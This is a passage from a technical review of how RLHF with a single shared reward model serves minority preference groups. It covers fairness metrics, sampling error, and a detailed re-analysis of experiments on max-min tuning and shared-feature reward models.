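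Neither number shows which users have the lowest accuracy, so Zhao and colleagues fit a straight line relating each user's accuracy to the user's *support rate*. In the 100-user simulation, this is the average fraction of other users who agree with the user's choices, and in the style simulation it is the fraction of users who prefer the same style. The slope for the standard reward model in the 100-user simulation was 0.77, so users with 10 percentage points more support had about 7.7 points higher accuracy. Even if the line were flat, accuracy could still differ widely between users with the same support rate. In the style simulation, the line is fitted to only three support rates (5%, 25% and 60%).

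All of these measures can improve because one group does worse. In the style simulation, giving extra weight to minority labels lowered the slope of a personalised reward model from 0.24 to 0.17. Minority accuracy rose from 69.7% to 72.7%, but majority accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.4%, and overall accuracy fell from 77.1% to 75.8%. Zhao and colleagues therefore insist on reading the fairness measures together with accuracy.

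### Gold reward and win rate

Accuracy describes the reward model, while users meet the policy. If the experimenter constructed the groups, the rule that defines what a group wants can also score the tuned model's responses. The *gold reward* for group $g$ is the average of that score,

$$G_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_g^*(x,y)\big]$$

with $r_g^*$ the group's rule. It needs no human judges and has no labelling error, but it measures only what the rule contains. If a group's rule rewards short text, a useless three-word reply gets a high gold reward. Different groups' scores can also have different units. Chakraborty and colleagues had one group that wanted positive film reviews, scored by a sentiment classifier, and another that wanted short ones, scored by length. A gain of 0.2 in sentiment and a saving of ten tokens have no common scale. One remedy is to divide each group's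 gain over the starting model by the gain it would get from a policy tuned for it alone.

A *win rate* puts groups on the same scale. It is the probability that a judge who applies the group's preferences chooses the tuned model's response over that of a comparison model:

$$W_g(\pi, \pi_0) = \Pr\big[y \succ_g y_0\big], \qquad y \sim \pi,\; y_0 \sim \pi_0$$

In the larger experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, GPT-4 judged responses against those of the starting model. A win rate measures how often a response is better, not by how much, and it depends heavily on the model used for comparison. The 80/20 example shows this at β = 1, where the shared policy writes A 74% of the time, the starting model writes A and B equally often, and identical responses count as half a win each.

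| Shared policy compared with | Majority's win rate | Minority's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 40% |
| The group's own best policy | 44% | 24% |

The minority's 40% in the first row shows that tuning left it worse off than no tuning. The second row measures what each group loses by sharing a reward model, and even the majority loses slightly. The majority's 60% is close to the 66% of comparisons with the starting model that a policy tuned for the majority alone would win.

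With real language models, comparing the tuned model with the starting model has another weakness. Tuning usually makes responses more fluent and better organised, which nearly everyone likes, so both groups can have win rates above 50% even when one of them benefits far less than it could.

### The alignment gap

The alignment gap compares the shared policy with the best one for the group, as measured by the group's own version of the tuning objective. For group $u$ with reward $r_u$, this objective is

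$$F_u(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Chakraborty and colleagues define the gap as $F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi)$, where $\pi_u^*$ is the policy that maximises $F_u$ and $\pi$ is the shared one. The definition has a much simpler equivalent. For a single prompt, the exact solution of the tuning objective is $\pi_u^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_u(y)/\beta}/Z_u$. Solving it for the reward gives

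$$r_u(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_u^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z_u$$

Putting this into $F_u$ makes the starting model cancel:

$$F_u(\pi) = \beta\log Z_u + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_u^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta \log Z_u - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u^*)$$

The KL term vanishes when $\pi = \pi_u^*$, so the group's best attainable value is $\beta \log Z_u$, and subtracting leaves

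$$F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u^*)$$

With many prompts, both sides are averaged over the prompts. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) uses the same rearrangement to show that tuning with a KL penalty approximates a target distribution. Here each group has its own target, and the gap for a group is β times the shared policy's distance from that group's target.

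In the 80/20 example at β = 1, the shared policy writes A 74% of the time, while the minority's best policy would write it 10% of the time. The minority's gap is

$$0.74\log\frac{0.74}{0.10} + 0.26\log\frac{0.26}{0.90} = 1.16$$

and the majority's, with 0.90 and 0.10 exchanged, is 0.10. The minority's expected reward is 1.41 points lower than under its own policy, but the shared policy stays closer to the starting model, which recovers 0.25 points.

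| KL weight β | Minority's gap | Majority's gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | less than 0.001 |

At β = 0.1, the minority loses almost all of the 2.20 points that separate the two responses, and the majority loses nothing. At β = 10, the minority's gap is small, even though the shared policy writes the minority's preferred response only 47% of the time. This is because the penalty is so strong that even the minority's best policy would write that response only 55% of the time. An alignment gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing β. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, make the general point that under strong regularisation, losses on this objective can differ greatly from losses in reward alone.

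Comparing gaps between groups also requires a common reward scale. Rewards fitted to choices reflect how consistently people choose, so a group with a lot at stake can have a gap no larger than that of a group with mild but consistent tastes.

A researcher can estimate the gap by sampling responses from the shared policy, averaging $\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_u^*(y)$ and multiplying by β. This requires training a policy for the group, which will only approximate the best policy $\pi_u^*$. If the researcher instead subtracts the shared policy's $F_u$ from that of an imperfect benchmark policy $\hat\pi_u$, the result is smaller than the true gap by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_u\,\|\,\pi_u^*)$. A benchmark trained on a small group's few labels can therefore make the loss from sharing a policy look smaller than it is.

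Even a perfect benchmark treats the group as a unit, so a group can have no alignment gap while many of its members are badly served. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, also compare each group with its own best policy, but they measure what that benchmark leaves out. They subtract the average utility of the group's best single policy from the average utility members would have if each always received a personal favourite. The difference is large if members disagree among themselves or if the limit on moving away from the starting model rules out their favourites.

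### Four sources of a group's loss

A group may do worse under the shared policy than under its own for several reasons, which need different remedies. *Conflict* is the loss that remains under a fair compromise, because no one policy suits everybody. *Aggregation* is the further loss from weighting the groups differently from that compromise. *Estimation* is the loss from fitting the reward model to too little data, and *optimisation* is the loss when the tuned model falls short of the exact solution for its reward.

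Brodkey and colleagues give a minimal case of conflict. Two equally common types of user want opposite responses, and each response is worth 1 to the users who want it and 0 to the others. Any policy that ignores user type averages one half, while a policy that gives each type the response it wants averages 1.

In the 80/20 example, the compromise used to split the gap is the policy that maximises the equally weighted average of the two groups' objectives. By symmetry, this policy writes A and B equally often. Two of the sources contribute nothing to the gap because the example assumes unlimited data and exact tuning.

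| Source | Minority's loss | Majority's loss | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 0.51 | 0.51 | Separate policies |
| Aggregation | 0.65 | −0.41 | Different group weights |
| Estimation | 0 | 0 | More labels |
| Optimisation | 0 | 0 | Better tuning |
| Total | 1.16 | 0.10 | |

Aggregation helps the majority, so the majority's loss from aggregation is negative. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives the same pattern for individuals. When RLHF misses the policy with the highest average welfare, people whose preferences favour that policy lose and people with opposing preferences gain. How much of a loss is due to conflict and how much to aggregation depends on which compromise one considers fair, which cannot be determined by measurement.

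Estimation error can also either raise or lower a reward model's accuracy for a group. In the simulation with five writing styles, the imperfectly fitted model was more accurate for the minority than a perfect fit would have been.

None of the measures separates all four sources of the gap. The disagreement rate reflects conflict alone, provided that both groups label the same pairs often enough to show which response each group prefers. Group accuracy can include conflict, aggregation and estimation, but not optimisation, because it is measured before tuning. Gold reward, win rate and a measured alignment gap include all four.

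Separating the effects of aggregation and estimation also depends on the design of the experiment. Adding majority labels while keeping the minority's labels unchanged shifts the weights toward the majority without making the minority's data scarcer. If the total number of labels is fixed, reducing the minority's share changes both aggregation and estimation. Adding labels in constant proportions shows the effect of estimation.

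Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to reach it, which suggests a way to check the optimisation step. One can draw many responses from the starting model, weight each by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the learned reward, and compare the weighted responses with the tuned model's. If they match, tuning has reached its target, and any remaining loss comes from the reward.

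### Sampling error

A win rate measured on $n$ prompts has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{n}}$$

Chakraborty and colleagues used 50 prompts, so win rates near 50% have a standard error of about 7 points. A 95% interval extends roughly 14 points either way, and a measured win rate of 45% is compatible with a true one of 55%. Cutting the standard error to 2 points would take 625 prompts. The difference between two win rates from separate sets of 50 prompts has a standard error of 10 points. Testing both models on the same prompts and analysing the difference on each prompt usually reduces that standard error.

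The standard error formula is unreliable for small samples. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), nominal 95% intervals based on it contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 test items, and less often with fewer. If a reward model is right on all 20 of a user's test pairs, the formula gives a standard error of zero. For the same result, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives recommended there, runs from 84% to 100%.

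The formula also assumes independent observations. Bowyer and colleagues show that intervals are too narrow when the analysis ignores clusters of related test questions. Several labels from one annotator also form a cluster, so 200 labels from five people can carry much less information about a group than 200 labels from 200 people. The standard error also leaves out variation between training runs, which cannot be measured by adding prompts.

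Picking out the worst-served group by its measured win rate tends to exaggerate how badly that group is served. Suppose ten groups all have a true win rate of 50%, and each is measured on its own 50 prompts. By chance alone, the lowest result will be about 39% on average, and the highest about 61%. Naming the minority group in advance avoids this bias, because chance then plays no part in selecting it.

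Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common summaries of differences between groups are too large on average for the same reason. For the variance between groups, the excess has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{measured variance}\big] = \text{true variance} + \text{average squared standard error}$$

One can therefore estimate the last term and subtract it. Bootstrapping, which resamples the data to get an error bar, adds the noise a second time, so Lum and colleagues subtract a second correction. On a dataset of American incomes, differences in a model's performance between groups were statistically significant under the usual measures but not under the corrected one.

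The same bias affects the spread between users in the simulation by Zhao and colleagues, which had 100 users with only 20 test pairs each. If the true accuracy had been 83.2% for every user, chance alone would have produced a coefficient of variation of about 0.10, more than half of the 0.19 they measured. Subtracting the sampling variance lowers the 0.19 to about 0.17, so most of the inequality in that experiment is real.

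## Experiments that vary the size of a constructed minority

Researchers can test how much a group's share of the labels matters by constructing two groups with different preferences, mixing their labels in various proportions and measuring how each group fares. Chakraborty and colleagues did this in 2024, first with film reviews and then with a chatbot, and later studies have reused their design.

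### Positive reviews and short reviews

For the film-review experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small language model, on reviews from the public IMDb collection. They used the result as both the starting policy and the basis for the reward model. They then built preference pairs for two groups. The majority always chose the text that a sentiment classifier rated as more positive, and the minority always chose the shorter text. The majority supplied 80% of the labels and the minority 20%. The researchers fitted one reward model to all the labels and tuned GPT-2 against it.

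Chakraborty and colleagues scored the tuned model's output with both groups' gold rewards. The text was highly positive, as the majority wanted, but longer than the minority wanted. They conclude that a single reward model did not reflect the minority's preference.

Pooling alone doesn't explain this result, because the two groups' preferences are compatible. A review can be both positive and short, and the majority had no preference about length, since its chosen and rejected texts were about equally long. Suppose two reviews are equally positive but one is shorter. The majority's labels would split evenly and the minority's would all go to the shorter review, giving it $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 60\%$ of the pooled labels. A well-fitted reward model would score it 0.41 points higher. At β = 0.1, exact tuning would multiply the odds in its favour by about 58.

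The long reviews must therefore have another cause. The reward model may have missed a weak signal about length, or tuning may have stopped well short of the exact solution. The starting model may also have favoured long reviews so strongly that the KL penalty preserved them. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also used only one mix of labels, so it doesn't show how the outcome depends on the minority's share.

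### GPT-4 in the role of the annotators

The chatbot experiment varied each group's share and used groups that conflict more directly. Its data came from *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a paper on tuning chatbots to individual tastes. The researchers wrote three pairs of opposed instructions and had GPT-4 choose between responses according to one instruction at a time.

| Dataset | Group A's preferred response | Group B's preferred response |
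|---|---|---|
| P1 (expertise) | Easy for an elementary school student to understand | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
| P2 (informativeness) | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with all the background |
| P3 (style) | Friendly, witty and funny, like a close friend | Unfriendly |

Chakraborty and colleagues gave each group 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. All the users in a group followed the same instruction, so the 30 training users are in effect one annotator whose labels come in 30 batches. In the balanced mix, each group contributed 30 users. In the uneven mixes, group A outnumbered group B by 2:1, 6:1 or 10:1. The paper doesn't give the number of users in these mixes, but if group A had no more than 30, group B had at most 15, 5 and 3.

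For each mix, the researchers trained a single reward model and used it to tune Tulu2-7B, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. They measured the reward models' accuracy only on P1 but compared the tuned models on all three datasets.

### Reward accuracy as the minority shrinks

In the table, the "majority" wants school-level answers and the "minority" wants PhD-level ones. The last column weights each group's accuracy by its share of the users. It isn't in the paper but follows from the other figures.

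| Mix | Minority's share | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average of the two groups | Average weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 33% | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 14% | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 9% | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

When the two groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the PhD-level group's choices slightly better than the other group's. When the PhD-level group was outnumbered two to one, the model's accuracy on that group fell to about chance, and it kept falling as the group's share shrank. Accuracy on the majority rose by 6 points at 2:1 and then stayed close to 72%.

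Chakraborty and colleagues report a "total" accuracy that weights the two groups equally, even when the minority supplies only 9% of the users. With this weighting, accuracy falls from 68.6% at 1:1 to 56.8% at 10:1. A developer would more likely test on data with the same mix as the training data, and would then see 68.6% at 1:1 and 68.9% at 10:1. The developer could not tell from those overall figures that the reward model had become worse than chance for the minority.

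Most of the minority's loss occurs between 1:1 and 2:1, which accounts for 21.6 of the 28.4 points it loses between 1:1 and 10:1. This is roughly what the arithmetic of pooled training predicts. If both groups choose equally consistently, accuracy should change abruptly at equal shares and stay flat on either side.

Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 0.4%, which suggests 250 test pairs per group and a standard error of about 3 points. The abrupt fall from 70.4% to 48.8% is about five times the standard error of the difference, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The slower decline from 48.8% to 42.0% is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. At 42.0%, the minority's accuracy is about two and a half standard errors below 50%, which is reasonable evidence that the reward model had learned preferences opposed to the minority's.

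The group that wanted PhD-level answers was the smaller one in every uneven mix, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of a group's share from the effect of what it wants. In the balanced mix, the reward model predicted this group's choices at least as well as the other's, which is some evidence that its preference wasn't harder to learn. Running the experiment again with the shares reversed would have separated the two effects.

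### How often the groups disagree

The balanced mix also limits how much the two groups can disagree. If both judged the same pairs, the average of their accuracies can't exceed the agreement ceiling, so

$$1 - \frac{d}{2} \ge 0.686 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \le 0.628$$

The 10:1 mix gives a lower bound on the disagreement rate $d$. A reward model can be right for one group and wrong for the other only on disputed pairs, so the difference between the two accuracies can't exceed $d$. That difference is 29.6 points, so $d$ is at least 0.296. On these figures, GPT-4 would have chosen the same response under both instructions for between 37% and 70% of pairs, even though the instructions sound like complete opposites. This is plausible, because a clear and correct answer may beat a confused one for either reader.

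The average of the two accuracies fell by 11.8 points between 1:1 and 10:1. This can't be only because the reward model sided with the majority on more of the disputed pairs, since that would leave the average unchanged. If the groups judged the same pairs, the reward model must have become less accurate on pairs where they agree.

This splits the minority's 28.4-point loss at 10:1 into two parts. The reward model's shift toward the majority on disputed pairs accounts for 16.6 points, and extra errors on pairs where the groups agree account for the other 11.8. Those errors lowered the majority's accuracy by the same 11.8 points, so the majority gained only 4.8 points overall. If the groups disagreed on half of the pairs, for example, the reward model would have matched the majority on 46% of disputed pairs at 1:1 and 80% at 10:1, while its accuracy on agreed pairs would have fallen from 87%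 to 64%.

Changing the groups' relative weights should not make the model do worse where the groups agree, but a smaller training set might. If the majority had 30 users in every mix, the total fell from 60 users at 1:1 to 33 at 10:1. About two fifths of the minority's loss could then come from the smaller training set rather than from the majority outvoting it.

The groups may also have judged different pairs. Jang and colleagues had another model, Tulu-30B, write both responses in a pair under the same instruction that GPT-4 would later use to judge them. The school-level group would therefore compare two attempts at simple writing, and the PhD-level group two attempts at technical writing. A single reward model could in principle satisfy both groups by preferring the simpler of two simple answers and the more technical of two technical ones. The agreement ceiling of $1 - d/2$ would then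 not apply, and the minority's loss would mean that the model had failed to learn an available compromise.

Jang and colleagues added comparisons with a neutral response and a negative one, because reward models trained only on comparisons between two responses of the desired kind worked less reliably in tuning. The added comparisons would put the groups in more direct conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues don't specify whether they used them, so the true disagreement rate is unknown.

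### Win rates after tuning

Chakraborty and colleagues compared the tuned models on 50 test prompts that Jang and colleagues had selected from an existing collection, such as whether a banana is a fruit or a herb. GPT-4 judged each tuned model's responses against those of the original Tulu2-7B, using the relevant group's instruction. A win rate below 50% means that the group would have been better off with the untuned model. The bottom row gives the results for max-min tuning, the remedy that Chakraborty and colleagues propose.

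| Training | P1A | P1B | P2A | P2B | P3A | P3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8% | 44.0% | 55.6% | 51.7% | 55.6% | 48.9% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8% | 48.0% | 52.1% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 46.7% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |

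In the balanced mix, tuning improved the model for all six groups. In the uneven mixes, it always improved the model for the majority, but in eight of nine cases it made the model worse for the minority. The exception was the group that wanted informative answers, in the 2:1 mix.

These losses are more striking because tuning usually brings some general improvement. When Jang and colleagues tuned a similar model on GPT-4's judgements of which response was better in general, it beat its starting model in 55.5% of comparisons, averaged over eight combinations of the preferences in the first table. A minority's win rate falls below 50% only if the harm from the majority's preferences outweighs this benefit.

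The individual figures are too uncertain to support much on their own. Chakraborty and colleagues give no error bars, and with only 50 prompts even the lowest figure, 44.0%, is compatible with no harm. The number of judgements behind each figure is also unclear. The formula that Jang and colleagues used drops ties, which would leave at most 50 decisions. But the figure for P1B in the balanced mix is 51.97% to two decimal places, and no fraction with a denominator below 127 rounds to that. GPT-4 may have judged each prompt several times, or the figure may be an average over several runs. Repeated judgements would reduce random variation in the judging, but not the uncertainty from using only 50 prompts.

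The minority's win rate doesn't always fall as its share shrinks. On P1 it drops to 44.0% at 2:1, rises to 48.0% at 6:1 and drops again to 45.1% at 10:1. With so few prompts, chance could easily produce this pattern. Averaged over the three datasets, the minority's win rate falls at every step, from 52.9% at 1:1 to 48.2% at 2:1, 48.0% at 6:1 and 45.4% at 10:1, while the majority's stays between 55.0% and 56.3%. The largest drop is again between 1:1 and 2:1.

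In all nine uneven runs, the gap between the majority and the minority was larger than in the balanced run on the same dataset. This consistency across datasets is better evidence than any single number. The nine comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same prompts and only three balanced runs, but random variation alone would seldom shift all of them in the same direction.

Where the experiment measured both, higher reward accuracy did not always come with a higher win rate. In the balanced mix on P1, the reward model was more accurate for the PhD-level group (70.4% against 66.8%), but the tuned model had a lower win rate for that group (52.0% against 56.0%). This may be because an answer that only a PhD student could follow is harder for a small model to write than a simple one. The minority's win rate on P1 was also lowest at 2:1, where its reward accuracy was higher than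 at 6:1 or 10:1.

GPT-4 supplied the training labels and also judged the results, so the experiment is consistent in applying the same standard that defined the groups. But any quirk in how GPT-4 interprets "unfriendly" or "concise" affects both the training and the test, and the win rates don't show that people with those preferences would agree. Jang and colleagues had 24 crowdworkers repeat their comparisons. GPT-4 preferred the output of their main method to that of its closest rival in 53.0% of decisions, while the crowdworkers preferred it in only 43.8%. That 9-point difference is larger than the average fall in the minority's win rate between 1:1 and 10:1.

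The preferences are also unusual. Few people want a chatbot to be unfriendly, and fewer want it to be unfriendly whatever they ask. Someone who wants a technical answer about their own field may want a simple one about another. Experiments on groups with opposed, unvarying preferences can show whether a single reward model can fail a minority, but not how often real groups conflict this strongly.

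### Clustering the annotators and helping the worst-off group

As a remedy, Chakraborty and colleagues propose fitting a separate reward model to each group and then tuning one policy to serve the worst-off group as well as possible. The groups don't need to be known beforehand, but each label must be linked to the user who gave it. The developer also has to choose the number of groups, which was two in these experiments.

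The method finds the groups by expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between guessing who belongs together and refitting the models to that guess. It starts with two reward models. Each user $h$ goes to the reward model that makes that user's recorded choices most probable:

$$u(h) = \arg\max_{u} \prod_{i \in D_h} \sigma\big(r_u(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r_u(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

where $D_h$ is the set of comparisons that the user judged. Each reward model then trains on the choices of the users assigned to it, and the two steps repeat until the assignments settle. After four rounds, the procedure had sorted all the users correctly. This was a fairly easy test, because the users in a group had identical instructions and the two instructions were opposites.

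Tuning then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lower expected reward, regardless of the groups' sizes, and updates the policy to raise that reward. When that group's expected reward exceeds the other's, the next update raises the other's instead.

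On the film reviews, where the minority supplied 20% of the labels, max-min tuning produced text that was both positive and short. The chatbot results are harder to interpret. Max-min tuning gave all six groups win rates above 50%, which Chakraborty and colleagues contrast with the poor results for minorities in the uneven mixes. But the max-min models appear to have trained on equal numbers of users from each group, so this comparison changes the data as well as the method. The fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on the balanced mix. Max-min tuning still did better for all six groups, but by only 2.9 points on average, and nearly half of the total gain came from an 8-point improvement for the PhD-level group.

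It is also hard to tell which group is worst off. Only differences between scores affect a reward model's predictions, so the minority's reward model could give every response a score 10 points higher and still make the same predictions. The majority would then always appear to have the lower reward, and max-min tuning would tune for the majority alone. The published algorithm has no step that puts the two reward models on a common scale.

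A related test suggests that using the lowest group's reward doesn't always protect the group it is meant to help. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) studied a system in which a central server combines the rewards of several groups. On one measure, using the lowest reward made the groups' results almost equal, with a fairness index of about 0.99, but the worst-served group's alignment score was only about 0.28. Another rule gave slightly less equal results, with an index of 0.97, but raised the worst-served group's score to 0.31. The lowest-reward rule worked differently from the algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues, so this is only indirect evidence about their method.

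Real users may also be harder to sort than simulated ones. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* argues that methods of this kind depend on stable and coherent groups, but people's preferences shift. Many small clusters leave each reward model with little data, while a few large ones can hide disagreement among their members.

### Tests on newer models

Tulu2-7B dates from 2023, and few researchers have repeated the single-reward part of the experiment on later models. Zhao and colleagues came closest in 2026, using Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. In their simulation with five writing styles, the standard reward model was 47 points less accurate for users who preferred the three rare styles than for other users. Chakraborty and colleagues found a 30-point gap at a ratio of 10:1.

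The rare preferences were not especially hard to learn. When Zhao and colleagues continued training a personalised reward model only on users who preferred the rare styles, its accuracy for them reached 82.7%, while accuracy for everyone else fell to 49.4%. In one test case, a user who liked literary answers preferred job-hunting advice in rhyme. Before the extra training, the personalised model scored the rhyming answer 3.8 points below a plainer one, even though it had been given the user's identity and past preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap implies a 2% chance that the user would choose the rhyming answer.

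Their other simulation, with 100 users, is less relevant here. Ten existing reward models scored eight responses to each prompt, and each simulated user combined the ten scores with random weights. Zhao and colleagues drew the weights so unevenly that nearly every user followed one model, so each model had about ten users. The users counted as the minority had unusual tastes but didn't belong to a smaller group, so the low accuracy for them reflects how much they disagreed with other users rather than how few labels they supplied.

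Zhao and colleagues used one distribution of users in each simulation, so their results don't show what happens to a given group as its share changes. They also didn't tune a language model with the reward models they tested.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test with 60 simulated raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model predicted one group's choices with 56.2% accuracy and the other two groups' choices with 41.2% and 40.3%. Each group had 20 raters, so group size can't explain the difference, although the paper describes it as a majority dominating two minorities. The reward model was a simple logistic regression on numerical summaries of the text, trained on part of a set of 971 comparisons. Its overall accuracy was 46.9%, which is worse than guessing. At most,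 the test shows that a single reward model can predict the choices of some groups better than others even when the groups are the same size.

Several other studies borrow parts of the design to test remedies. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) compares an alternative with max-min tuning, and includes a case in which the numerical minority is not the group with the lowest reward. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses DPO on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as a baseline and tests whether the tuned model's responses represent groups in proportion to their size. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, look at the tuning step instead of the reward model. GRPO judges each response relative to others sampled at the same time, which they argue favours dominant preferences. When they instead compared each response with past rewards for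 users in the same preference group, training was faster and rewards were higher.

None of these studies repeats the full sequence of varying a minority's share, fitting one reward model to each mix, tuning a policy and measuring each group's win rate. The 2024 results on Tulu2-7B remain the main evidence from that sequence.

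## Telling the effect of a shared reward from the effect of scarce data

A reward model can predict a small group's preferences poorly because other people's labels outweigh the group's own, or because the group has supplied too few labels to learn from. Training separate reward models would address the first problem, while collecting more labels from the group would address the second. An experiment that shrinks a minority's share of the data usually introduces both problems at once, so researchers need comparison conditions that separate their effects.

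The 80/20 example shows how the two errors differ. The minority's own labels would put response A 2.20 points below B, while the pooled labels put it 1.05 points above. For the minority, the pooled model is therefore wrong by 3.25 points, and more labels in the same proportions won't help. A reward model fitted only to $n$ minority labels is right on average, with a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

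points, where $p = 0.1$ is the probability that the minority chooses A. That comes to 0.33 points with 100 labels and 0.11 with 900. For one pair of responses, sharing is by far the larger problem. But a real reward model has to judge responses that nobody has compared, which takes many more labels, so only experiments can show which effect is larger in practice.

### Separate reward models and a shrinking minority

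*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tests the effect of scarce data. It starts from the max-min method of Chakraborty and colleagues, which trains a separate reward model for each group. The minority's reward model is never trained on the majority's labels, so the majority can't outvote the minority there.

The first experiment used film reviews again, but with different groups. GPT-2 continued reviews from their first two to eight tokens. The majority wanted short text, while the minority's score gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. The researchers labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and varied the minority's share of the data from 20% down to 1%. For reference, they also tuned a policy on the true scoring rules. Both groups also share this gold-reward policy, so the gap between a group's results and its results under this policy leaves out the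 harm from sharing and mostly reflects errors in the learned rewards.

| Minority's share | Minority score, separate reward models | Minority score, shared features | Majority score, separate reward models | Majority score, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.567 | 0.670 |
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
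| Gold reward | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.848 | 0.848 |

With separate reward models, the minority's score fell from 0.673 to 0.590 as its share of the data shrank from 20% to 1%. Scarce data is the obvious explanation for this drop of 0.083. At 20%, the minority was already 0.135 below the gold-reward policy, so about three fifths of its shortfall at 1% was there before its share shrank. That earlier gap may have arisen because even a fifth of the labels was too few, or because GPT-2 makes a weak reward model. A run with equal shares would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

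The majority did even worse than the minority with separate reward models. At every share, it scored lower and fell further below its gold score. Even when it supplied 99% of the labels, it reached only 0.445, against 0.848 with the gold reward, which a lack of majority labels can't explain. Because separately fitted rewards have no common zero point, max-min tuning may have kept favouring the minority when the majority was worse off. If so, a badly fitted reward model for a small group can also harm the large group.

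### Sharing features instead of the reward

The remedy in *SharedRep-RLHF* is to let the groups share part of the reward model while keeping different rewards. Group $u$'s reward is

$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top B\, w_u$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers that a frozen language model computes from the text. The matrix $B$ condenses them into $K$ features, which the method learns from everyone's labels. Only the weights $w_u$ on those features belong to the group. Both groups in the film-review experiment like brevity, so the majority's labels carry information that is useful for the minority.

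With two shared features, the minority's score was higher than with separate reward models at every share, by 0.052 at 20% and by 0.097 at 1%. It also dropped by only 0.038 as the minority's share fell from 20% to 1%, less than half the decline with separate models. Win rates, which *SharedRep-RLHF* defines as the fraction of prompts on which a policy scores higher than the gold-reward policy, support this less clearly. Shared features raised the minority's win rate from 21.4% to 25.3% at a 1% share and from 24.0% to 31.5% at a 20% share, but with separate models the win rate was highest at 10%, not 20%.

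The paper also offers a proof that sharing features is better, but the proof relies on an error bound that can't hold in general. The bound for separate reward models shrinks with the square root of the group's own number of labels, while the bound for shared features shrinks with the square root of the total number from all groups. For a group with a 1% share, that is a tenfold difference. But the bound for shared features doesn't depend on how many labels the group supplied, so it would apply even to a group that supplied none, whose weights the data couldn't determine.

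The second experiment used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, and groups that conflicted more. Correctness made up 20% of each group's score. The other 80% was brevity for the majority and Socratic explanation (working through a problem by asking guiding questions) for the minority. The researchers tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics, and used 16 shared features.

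| Minority's share | Minority score, separate reward models | Minority score, shared features | Minority win rate, separate reward models | Minority win rate, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 31.7% | 22.8% |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| Gold reward | 0.415 | 0.415 | | |

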